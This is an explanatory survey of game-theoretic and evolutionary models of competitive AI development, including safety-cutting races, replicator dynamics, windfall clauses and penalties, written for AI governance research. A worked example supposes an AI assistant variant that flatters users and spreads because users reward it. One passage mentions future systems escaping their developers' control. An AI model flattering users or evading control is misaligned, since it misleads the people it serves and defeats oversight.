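# Evolutionary and multi-agent models of competitive AI development and their structural risks

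## What an evolutionary model of AI competition contains

Evolutionary models of AI development treat competition as a process in which some ways of building or using AI spread while others die out. Their mathematics comes from biology and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers use them to work out where an industry ends up when each firm responds to its rivals, and whether any firm wanted that outcome.

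Suppose two firms each have a new AI model almost ready for sale, and each can either spend three months testing it or release it at once. The payoffs here are illustrative, in arbitrary units. If both firms test, each earns 3. If both release at once, each earns 2, because they split the market and some untested products fail. If only one tests, it earns 1, while its rival takes most of the customers and earns 4. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns one more by releasing at once, so both release and earn 2 when they could have earned 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In models of AI races, the careful move is labelled Safe and the fast one Unsafe.

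Real companies face versions of this choice. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said it had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applies the game theory term to the wider question of whether to slow down. By then, OpenAI had paused some of its own training after a security breach, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that developers might have to pace their work. These cases show that firms do sometimes delay, but not how much a firm loses by delaying, which is the number a model needs.

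Classical game theory assumes that each firm reasons perfectly about the other. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that this is unrealistic even for two players, since A thinks about B, who is thinking about A, and so on without end. In the 1970s John Maynard Smith and George Price avoided this problem in biology by replacing the reasoning players with a population. They treated payoff as reproductive success, so strategies that earned more became more common. Firms don't have to understand the game for this to happen, as long as they drop what loses money and copy what their more successful rivals do.

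An evolutionary model of AI competition needs competitors, some way in which they differ, a measure of success, and a rule for how success spreads. The measure of success is called fitness, and it is the rate at which others copy or keep a strategy, system or trait, whatever its merit, so a dangerous shortcut that every rival imitates has high fitness.

The competitors in an evolutionary model can be development teams, AI systems or habits. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, models development teams, some of which skip tests to reach the market sooner. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models competing AI systems and defines a system's fitness as the computing resources that people allot to the successors it designs. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose studying habits in the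 same way, such as which decisions people hand over to AI and under what conditions.

| Who competes | What varies | What counts as success | How success spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Safe or Unsafe development | Payoff from the race | Firms imitate rivals that do better |
| AI systems | The design of the program | Computing resources for its successors | Programs design successors and people choose which to run |
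| Habits of using AI | What people delegate, and to which system | How well people with the habit do | Other people take up the habit |

The idea of treating machines as the competitors goes back to Samuel Butler's 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler wrote that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

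### Structural risk

In the two-firm example, neither firm means to hurt anyone or misjudges its own interests, but harm still results. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that such cases did not fit well into the usual categories of misuse, in which people use a system unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. They added a structural perspective. Structural risk is harm that comes from the incentives and setting in which actors operate, rather than from a single accident or misuse.

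Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risk from misuse and accident risk by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. Cutting off a malicious user's access reduces the chance of misuse, and making a hurried engineer more patient reduces the chance of an accident, but a structural risk stays about the same when only one agent changes. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

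In the two-firm case, this test means that one firm appoints a chief executive who insists on testing its product. Its rival still releases at once and wins most of the customers, who therefore still get an untested product. The new executive does some good when there are only two firms, but the effect would be hard to notice in a market of fifty, so the result is a matter of degree rather than a yes or no.

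The categories also overlap, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example shows. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash was an accident, but the engineers' incentives had made it more likely.

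AI also influences the setting. If AI made a country's nuclear missiles easier to locate, that country's leaders might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even though no AI system had failed and nobody had misused one.

### How success spreads

The standard equation for a very large population is the replicator equation, and the process it describes is called replicator dynamics. It gives the speed at which a strategy's share of the population changes:

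rate of change of x = x × (π − π̄)

Here x is the strategy's share of the population, π is its payoff, and π̄ is the population's average payoff. The share grows when π is above π̄ and shrinks when it is below.

When a large number of firms meet in random pairs and play the release game, Unsafe always earns exactly one more than Safe, so the equation for the growth of the Unsafe share, x, reduces to x × (1 − x). When a tenth of firms are Unsafe, their share grows by 9 percentage points per unit of time. The rate peaks at 25 points when half are Unsafe, then falls as Safe firms become scarce. Eventually every firm is Unsafe, and the industry's average payoff has fallen from 3 to 2. Selection can make every firm poorer because a strategy spreads whenever it earns more than the current average, regardless of what the firms could earn by all changing together.

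This result depends on the payoffs. Suppose a liability law cuts an Unsafe firm's payoff against a Safe rival from 4 to 2.5 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Safe is now the better reply to a Safe rival (3 against 2.5), but Unsafe is still the better reply to an Unsafe one (2 against 1). Traulsen and Hauert call such a situation bistable because the population can settle at either extreme. With these numbers, all firms end up Unsafe if more than a third start out that way, and all end up Safe if fewer do. If the payoffs instead make each strategy do better than the other when it is rare, the population remains a mixture of both.

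Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of an AI model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. In an evolutionary model, willingness is a strategy that competition can weed out, while a requirement backed by a penalty changes the payoffs.

Firms don't breed, so the equation needs some justification outside biology. Imitation supplies it. In the usual imitation rule, one firm chosen at random looks at another and copies its strategy with a probability that rises with the payoff gap:

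probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−w × gap))

The gap is the other firm's payoff minus the firm's own, and w, the intensity of selection, sets how much payoffs matter. At w = 0, the firm copies half the time. With w = 1 and a gap of 1, it copies 73% of the time. With a gap of −1, it still copies 27% of the time, so the rule allows for mistakes. With w = 5 and a gap of 1, it copies more than 99% of the time.

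Only some copying rules lead exactly to the replicator equation. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) derives it, as the population becomes infinitely large, for firms that copy only rivals that did better, with a probability proportional to the gap. The curved rule above, known as the Fermi rule, does not yield the equation exactly. If firms compare their average payoffs, the better of two strategies still spreads under the Fermi rule, but at a different speed than under the replicator equation.

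Population size is a bigger worry, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI and luck matters in small groups. A strategy with no advantage that starts in one of N firms will spread to all of them with probability 1/N, which is 1% for a hundred firms and 20% for five. Many race models therefore replace the equation with probabilities for a finite population, and Han's own example has 100 development teams.

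Under both the replicator equation and pure imitation, a strategy that vanishes never returns, because nobody is left to copy. Real firms can revive an old practice or invent a new one, so modellers who want to allow for this have to add it explicitly.

### Conditions for selection and the Price equation

Replicator dynamics assumes that selection is at work. The usual checklist for whether it is at work in a given population comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, whose *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity, or retention when nothing is literally born). Lewontin wrote that a population will undergo evolutionary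 change while all three hold.

These conditions don't require genes, and Lewontin says that cultural inheritance would do. Competitors also don't need to fight over a scarce resource. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Similarly, two families of AI models could both gain users while one steadily lost share to the other. Whether AI systems meet the conditions is a disputed factual question.

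Lewontin also stressed that selection can act at several levels at once, in opposite directions. In one mould he describes, mutant particles crowd out normal ones inside the cell, but an organism left with only mutant particles dies. A result about AI systems competing inside a firm therefore may not hold for firms competing in a market.

Philosophers have found exceptions to the checklist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists several, including populations that meet all three conditions but do not change because selection holds them at a stable mixture of traits. The philosopher Samir Okasha describes another. Parents with a trait may have more offspring on average, and offspring may resemble their parents on average, yet the trait may fail to spread because the parents with the most offspring are the ones whose offspring don't resemble them. Detecting this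 requires measuring both how many offspring each parent has and how closely those offspring resemble it.

The Price equation, named after the same George Price, does that. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in this form:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the trait and w is fitness, scaled so that its average is 1. The first term is the covariance of fitness and trait, which measures how much the two vary together, and it gives the change due to selection. The second term gives the change due to imperfect transmission, where Δz is the difference in trait between a parent and its copies and E is an average over all parents. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, starts from an equivalent version that is easier to use by hand. For each type, one multiplies the change in its share by its trait value and its new share by the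 change in its trait value, then adds up the results for all types.

Suppose an AI assistant exists in two variants, each with half of all running copies. The first flatters its users and the second does not, so the trait value is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Users like flattery, so the first variant has fitness 1.2 and the second 0.8. After one round, the first variant's share is 0.5 × 1.2 = 60%. Selection has raised the trait's frequency by 10 percentage points. Now suppose that a fifth of the new copies of the first variant lose the trait, perhaps because the developer retrains them. That removes a fifth of 60%, or 12 points. The trait ends at 48%, below its initial 50%, even though selection favoured it. If one in six of those copies had lost the trait instead, the two effects would have cancelled.

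In this example, people can alter the first term by changing what they reward, or the second by changing what gets passed on.

The Price equation is an identity that holds for any two populations linked by descent, and it predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that. In his view, the equation defines selection, and forecasting requires other models. In the example of the flattering assistant, the first round is the same whether the first variant is popular for its flattery or its speed, but the second round differs. If flattery attracts users, the copies that lost it drop to fitness 0.8, and with the same rate of loss the trait falls to about 46%. If speed attracts them, those copies keep fitness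 1.2, and the trait falls to about 44%.

### Conditional results

Every prediction from these models is conditional: if the payoffs have certain values and firms copy one another in a certain way, then Unsafe takes over. The mathematics can prove that this conclusion follows from the assumptions without showing that the assumptions hold for any real industry. In the release game, changing a single payoff from 4 to 2.5 turned certain takeover by Unsafe into an outcome that depends on where the firms start. Knowing which case applies would require measuring that payoff. Han, who builds such models, concedes that data on the risks and gains of cutting corners are usually missing early in a technology's development, when regulators would most want them. Han and colleagues also call models that mix people with simple artificial agents highly stylised.

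Evolutionary models of AI competition can show that a bad collective outcome doesn't require a bad actor, since one worked example is enough to prove that something is possible. They can also identify the quantities that the outcome depends on, so regulators and researchers know what to measure. Without those measurements, the models can't be used to estimate the date or probability of any event in the actual AI industry.

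## Why firms in a single race cut safety

In the release game, a firm either tested its product or did not. Real developers can test more or less thoroughly, and they differ in skill, so a firm with a large lead may be able to take more care than its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that includes both degrees of caution and differences in skill. In it, several teams race once to build the first very powerful AI, and the winner's precautions determine how likely the race is to end in disaster.

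Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. It is a random number, and every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, is equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score in the race is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, the capabilities of two teams differ by 3.3 points on average, and a team that skips every precaution gains only 1. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can overtake a careful leader by skipping precautions.

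The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, while a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's win than its own. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Taken literally, a remark by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, implies an enmity close to 1. He said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

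### How one team's cut leads to another's

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 points ahead, and enmity is 0.9. Both start at full safety. The leader is going to win, which is worth 1 to the leader and 0.1 to the laggard.

If the laggard cuts its safety to just under 0.7, it moves ahead, and its expected payoff rises from 0.1 to almost 0.7. The leader can retake first place by cutting its own safety slightly below 1. It gives up very little by doing this, whereas it would lose most of the prize by finishing second. The laggard then needs a slightly deeper cut to win, the leader responds with another cut, and both safety levels keep falling.

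Firms stop cutting safety when the laggard no longer finds winning worth the danger. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the laggard must lower its own safety to s − 0.3, which is also its chance of building a working AI. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.1 × s. The two payoffs are equal when s is one third. In general, the leader's safety settles at its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

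The leader therefore wins with a safety level of one third, and the race ends in disaster two times out of three. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. Yet racing has reduced both teams' expected payoffs, the leader's from 1 to 0.33 and the laggard's from 0.1 to 0.03. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) saw a similar response in people, who took more risks after an opponent had.

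### Enmity, the number of teams and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability μ | Enmity e | Teams | Nobody's known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
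| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, because a team that minds its rival's success less has less reason to take risks to prevent it. With two teams, μ = 1 and everyone's capability known, the risk is 67% at an enmity of 1, 42% at 0.5 and 23% at 0.25.

Extra teams usually raise the risk. When everyone's capability is known, a larger field tends to put the best two teams closer together, and a leader with a small lead can't take many precautions without being overtaken. When teams know only their own capability, the effect depends on μ. Strong teams then play safe and weak ones take risks, so a risky team wins only if every team is weak. At μ = 5, an all-weak field is less likely with five teams than with two, and the risk falls from 3% to 1%.

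Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised by the effect of information. The race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has little idea whether cutting safety would help it. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Once teams know their own strength, learning their rivals' strength can raise or lower the risk, as the first and third rows show.

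### Adding luck to the race

In this model the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the model but applies it to two states racing for a military technology, and lets a lead raise the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The chance follows the same curve as the Fermi rule for copying, with the lead in place of the payoff gap and a number m, called decisiveness, in place of w. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win, whatever the lead. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

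Whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities depends on how much luck affects the race. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and cut safety less, or that they are level and cut it heavily. When a small lead barely improves the chance of winning, even level rivals gain little by cutting safety, so openness does more good than harm. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9, open information is safer than private information until m, which rises as small leads become more decisive, reaches about 6. Above that, open information is more dangerous.

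Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War history to illustrate how information and the distance between rivals affect a race. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without showing how many they had, and the US Air Force believed that its own side was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly showed the Americans that they were in a close race, and they hurried their own satellite. Emery-Xu and colleagues give one case for each combination of information and distance, which makes the mechanism easier to believe but doesn't show how often it operates. They also concede that decisiveness is hard to measure.

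Secrecy looks worse still if rivals can react to each other during the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is high enough, the firms will not race forever, and each may hold back as long as the other does. This restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems, because a firm can then build a large lead before its rival responds. The case for ignorance in Armstrong and colleagues' model therefore depends partly on each team choosing its safety level only once.

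### Whether more competitors mean more danger

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that adding competitors can lower the risk of catastrophe, which reverses the result on the number of teams. In his model, each competitor releases its own version of a technology and decides how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make a version stronger, but if any version passes an unknown danger point, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Suppose that the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and that a version 10% stronger than its only rival wins about 95% of the time. Polborn's formula then gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two competitors and 32% with five. These are the safest outcomes that the competitors can sustain. The competitors could also all drop every restriction, because none of them gains by being the only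 careful one.

The models give different results because they make different assumptions about who can cause the disaster. When teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know nothing about capabilities, a team's safety cuts do harm only if that team wins. Each team wins less often in a larger field, so its own cuts put it at less risk. In Polborn's model, the most reckless version endangers everyone whether or not its maker wins, so a firm's risk from its own cuts stays almost the same as the field grows. The benefit of cutting safety shrinks, however, because a slightly stronger version is less likely to change who wins against four rivals than against one.

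Another model co-authored by Polborn has the opposite result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect that reaching the goal would leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win.

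Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, likewise finds that the risk of catastrophe rises with the number of AI companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan took the 75% as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of change is more informative than the levels. Gan assumes that danger adds up across companies and that each is responsible for an equal share of it, so when another company joins, each of the others takes a smaller share of the total into account.

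The case for or against merging AI companies therefore depends largely on whether the danger comes from the single least safe system or adds up across developers, and none of these papers measures which is true.

### The windfall clause

If enmity drives the race, one remedy is to make losing less painful. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise in advance to give away a large share of any extreme profits. Their main concern was fairness. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack added the promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model to test whether it would also make the race safer.

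Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner must donate, and let d be donation enmity, which measures how bad the donations are in a firm's eyes. At d = 0 the firm values the good cause as much as its own profit, and at d = 1 a donation is worth nothing to it. In their model, firms then behave as if enmity were

effective enmity = e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × d)

In the two-team example, enmity was 0.9 and the lead was 0.3. If both firms pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.5. The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so it rises from 0.33 to 0.60. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.33 to 0.54, because a disaster is much less likely, even though half its prize goes to causes it values slightly less than profit. A pledge of about 71% would bring full safety.

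Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to give up profit on its own. A firm that dislikes the causes chosen for the donations may still refuse. In their standard case, with two firms, μ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, pledging the whole prize makes firms better off only if donation enmity is at most about 0.4.

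Bova and colleagues also show that firms would rarely want to abandon the clause during the race, after learning who is ahead. This does not show that the winner would pay, and they acknowledge that a company with transformative AI might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The model also assumes that the prize can be divided like money, but a share of a rival's profits would do little to reassure a government that fears the rival's military power.

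### Whether safety has to slow development

This result depends on the assumption that safety subtracts from capability, written as c − s. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, objected that a team has to be safe in some respects for its AI to work at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues similarly that safety work at AI companies is hard to separate from work on product quality, so fierce competition should lead them to prevent many kinds of accident without being told to.

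Suppose we change the model so that the first 0.4 of safety does not slow a team down, because customers want it anyway. No team then gains by going below 0.4. In the two-team example, the leader can now keep its safety just under 0.7 and still win, so the risk of disaster falls from 67% to about 30%. If the teams were exactly level, competition would still push safety down, but only to 0.4 instead of 0.

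That floor helps only if the safety work customers pay for also prevents the disaster. Customers notice wrong answers and leaked data, and firms that fix them win business. Customers are much less able to detect a small chance that a future system escapes its developer's control. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that firms neglect these catastrophic risks, and cites stories of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories are evidence of pressure, but they don't show what share of safety work pays for itself, and the size of the floor depends on that share.

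More productive safety research can also change how fast firms race. In one of Gan's calculations, safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the companies kept the same speed, this would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63%, but they respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66%.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster by leading states to use more powerful versions of it. In its model, two states decide when to deploy a technology and how powerful a version to use. In one example with low enmity, both states can hold back the most powerful version if it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Below about 17%, both always use it. Lowering the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall risk, because the states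 would start using a version they had been avoiding. Once both states are already deploying it, further improvements reduce the risk.

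## How unsafe development spreads when firms copy the successful

In models of a one-shot race, each team predicts what its rivals will do and chooses a safety level in response. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead modelled a population of firms that race in pairs and copy those that earn more. Later papers added penalties, rewards, pledges, networks and regulators to the same race. Fernández Domingos and Han, and also *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), tested people and language models in versions of it.

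### The payoffs of the race

A firm must complete W development steps to win. A Safe firm completes one step per round and an Unsafe firm completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first firm to finish wins a prize, B, and firms that finish together split it. Along the way, both sell what they have built so far in a market worth b per round, which they share in proportion to their speeds. A Safe firm also pays c per round for its precautions.

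An Unsafe firm saves that cost, but with probability p_r a disaster wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. A firm that plays Safe in half its rounds runs half the risk, though the main comparison is between firms that always play Safe and firms that never do.

If b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, one round of the race pays a firm the following, before any prize or disaster:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
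|---|---|---|
| Firm plays Safe | b/2 − c = 1.0 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Firm plays Unsafe | s × b/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2.0 |

Unsafe earns 1.4 more whatever the rival does. The prize makes the difference much larger. Han and colleagues set B at 10,000 and W at 100, so two Safe firms that split the prize after 100 rounds get 50 each per round. An Unsafe firm racing a Safe one takes the whole prize in about 67 rounds, which comes to 150 per round. Two Unsafe firms finish together and get 75 each. With a disaster risk of 60%, the average payoffs per round are:

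| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm plays Safe | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Firm plays Unsafe | 61.0 | 30.8 |

Like the release game, this is a prisoner's dilemma: firms end up earning 30.8 per round when they could have earned 51.

### The dilemma zone

When the prize is this large, market income and safety costs hardly matter, so we can drop them and measure payoffs in units of B/2W, the prize money per round that each firm gets when both are Safe. A Safe firm then earns 1 against a Safe rival and 0 against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe firm earns 2s(1 − p_r) against a Safe rival and s(1 − p_r) against an Unsafe one.

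Firms do better in an all-Safe industry than in an all-Unsafe one if 1 is greater than s(1 − p_r), which means

p_r > 1 − 1/s

Which strategy spreads is a separate matter. Firms in the model copy one another by the Fermi rule and occasionally try a strategy at random. In a large population, a single Safe firm is more likely to convert an Unsafe industry than the reverse if Safe earns more when half the firms play each strategy. Game theorists call this risk dominance. In an evenly split industry, Safe earns 1/2 on average and Unsafe earns 3s(1 − p_r)/2, so selection favours Safe only if

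p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 appears because an Unsafe firm gets two shares of the prize when it meets a Safe rival and one share when it meets an Unsafe rival.

For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Including market income and safety costs raises the lower one to 34%. Firms earn more if all play Unsafe below the lower threshold, and if all play Safe above the upper one. In both ranges, selection favours the more profitable choice. The dilemma zone is the range between the thresholds, where firms would earn more if all played Safe but selection favours Unsafe.

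A dilemma can arise even when Unsafe firms are only 1% faster. The zone then runs from 1% to 67%, because even a slightly faster firm takes the entire prize from a Safe rival. The width of the zone therefore depends heavily on the winner-takes-all assumption.

Within this zone, a firm always gains by switching to Unsafe if the risk is below about 67% (for s = 1.5), so a rule requiring precautions would have to stay in force. Above 67%, a firm whose rivals are nearly all Safe loses by switching. At a risk of 70%, for example, Safe spreads by itself once about 81% of firms have adopted it. A temporary rule that got the industry past that point could have a lasting effect, as long as random experiments didn't push the share of Safe firms back below it.

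### Why regulation can count as harmful

If the disaster risk is 10%, each firm earns 69.3 per round in an all-Unsafe industry, compared with 51 in an all-Safe one. Han and colleagues call disaster risks below 33% the innovation zone and warn that forcing firms to play Safe there would lower social welfare, by which they mean the firms' average payoff.

The analysis also covers disasters that destroy some or all of a Safe rival's earnings. The thresholds for short races stayed the same, because a Safe firm racing an Unsafe one earns only 0.6 per round and has no chance of the prize, so it has almost nothing to lose. The analysis does not include harm to anyone outside the race.

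The following calculation, which is not in their paper, adds that harm. Let a disaster cost outsiders h times the value of the prize, and assume that one disaster ruins both firms when both are Unsafe. Two Unsafe firms still finish s times as fast as two Safe ones, but the expected value of each race to firms and outsiders together is now B × (1 − p_r − h × p_r). Everyone combined does better with Safe firms if

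p_r > (1 − 1/s) / (1 + h)

| Harm to outsiders, as a multiple of the prize | Risk above which Safe is better overall (s = 1.5) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.3% |

The upper threshold stays at 78%, since firms that copy high earners ignore losses to other people. If outsiders lose ten times the value of the prize in a disaster, the dilemma zone runs from 3% to 78%, and regulation is now needed across most of the range where it had looked harmful. Outsiders may also gain from successful AI, which would move the lower threshold back up. The result depends on the size of the harm from a disaster relative to the total benefit of success.

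The innovation zone also depends on how speed is valued in the model. Because payoffs are averages per round, winning 1.5 times as fast is worth 1.5 times as much, as if the firms could immediately start another race for an equally large prize. If there is only one prize and its date doesn't matter, two Unsafe firms share the same prize as two Safe ones, with the added risk of losing it. The dilemma zone then runs from 0% to 67%, and the innovation zone disappears. In an intermediate case, where Safe development takes three years, Unsafe development takes two, and a year's delay reduces the prize's value by about a tenth, the innovation zone ends at 9%.

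### More firms and longer races

Han and colleagues also worked out the thresholds for races among N firms. The lower one doesn't change, but the upper one rises with the number of firms, from 78% with two firms to 94% with five when s = 1.5. A larger group is more likely to include at least one Unsafe firm, which beats all the Safe ones.

Han and colleagues found that retaliation made no difference to the thresholds in short races. They tested a conditionally safe firm, which starts out safe and then copies its opponent's last move, a strategy that can sustain cooperation in many repeated games. Against an Unsafe rival, this firm falls half a step behind in the opening round and then moves at the same speed. It never closes the gap, so it loses the whole prize by half a step out of a hundred.

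Retaliation works better when a small lead is not decisive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously and plan ahead instead of copying successful rivals. Both firms race when risk is low, but at intermediate risk either racing or mutual restraint can sustain itself. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but racing can persist even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

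Long races change the incentives in Han and colleagues' model as well. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round while the market is worth 4, so speed matters much less than whether users discover that a firm has been Unsafe. When they do, they reject its product for that round, and a Safe rival gets the whole market. If users catch Unsafe firms half the time, Safe earns slightly more than Unsafe in an evenly split industry (1.4 against 1.35), even before counting losses from disasters. Selection then favours Safe at every level of risk, although firms would jointly earn more by playing Unsafe whenever the risk is below 33%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may need to encourage risk-taking in long races.

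The same advice is less convincing when nobody exposes Unsafe firms. In that case, the paper finds that selection favours conditionally safe firms once the risk of disaster exceeds 25%, while firms are collectively better off playing Safe only when it exceeds 50%. But the formula for a conditionally safe firm's payoff against an Unsafe rival omits the disaster risk, even though the firm plays Unsafe in every round after the first. If the firm runs the same risk as its rival, selection favours it only above 50%, and there is no gap in which regulators would want to encourage risk-taking.

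### Networks and unequal firms

In the models so far, every firm is equally likely to race every other, but real companies differ in how many markets they enter and how many rivals they meet. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates races on networks in which each firm competes with its neighbours and copies only them.

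The results hardly changed on a square grid, where every firm has four neighbours. They changed considerably on scale-free networks, where most firms have few rivals and a few firms, called hubs, have very many. In short races, unsafe play became less common across most of the dilemma zone but did not disappear. The effect was stronger when a firm's rivals also tended to compete with each other.

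Hubs probably help because they are rich and widely copied. Suppose a hub has 20 rivals that all end up copying it, and the disaster risk is 60%. A Safe hub then earns 20 × 51 = 1,020 per round, while an Unsafe hub earns 20 × 30.8 = 616. An Unsafe hub does well at first by beating Safe neighbours, but it loses that advantage as they copy it.

This works only if firms with more rivals earn more in total. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each firm's payoff by its number of rivals, the results were roughly the same as on the square grid. So the benefit comes from inequality in earnings as well as the shape of the network.

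Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some firms permanently Safe, starting with the best connected. In the dilemma zone for short races, fixing the hubs as Safe sharply reduced Unsafe play among the other firms, and fixing less connected firms as well brought much smaller reductions. In long races, one permanently Safe firm out of a thousand, placed at the largest hub, was usually enough to make the whole population Safe, even where the firms would have earned more by taking risks.

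These results suggest that a regulator could concentrate on a few influential companies. They are harder to apply to the most advanced AI, where a handful of developers all compete directly. That market looks more like the original model, in which every firm interacts with every other, than a network of a thousand firms with a few hubs. Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the real network looks like.

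### Penalties and rewards

Since speed decides short races, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies penalties and rewards that change firms' speed. Its model includes a punishing firm that always plays Safe and slows any rival that has just played Unsafe, perhaps by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge. Punishing takes effort, so it also slows the punisher.

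If punishment slows both firms by the same amount, selection favours the punishing firm over Unsafe when

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

where r is the number of rounds that a race between them lasts. Without any slowdown, r is W/s and the formula gives the original threshold of 78%. Slowing both firms by 0.75 steps per round lowers the threshold to 67%, and slowing both by a full step lowers it to 60%. In the latter case, the punisher comes to a complete stop and the Unsafe firm still wins, but it has to wait about 198 rounds for the prize instead of 67. If the penalty is strong enough to stop both firms, the threshold falls to 33% and the dilemma zone disappears.

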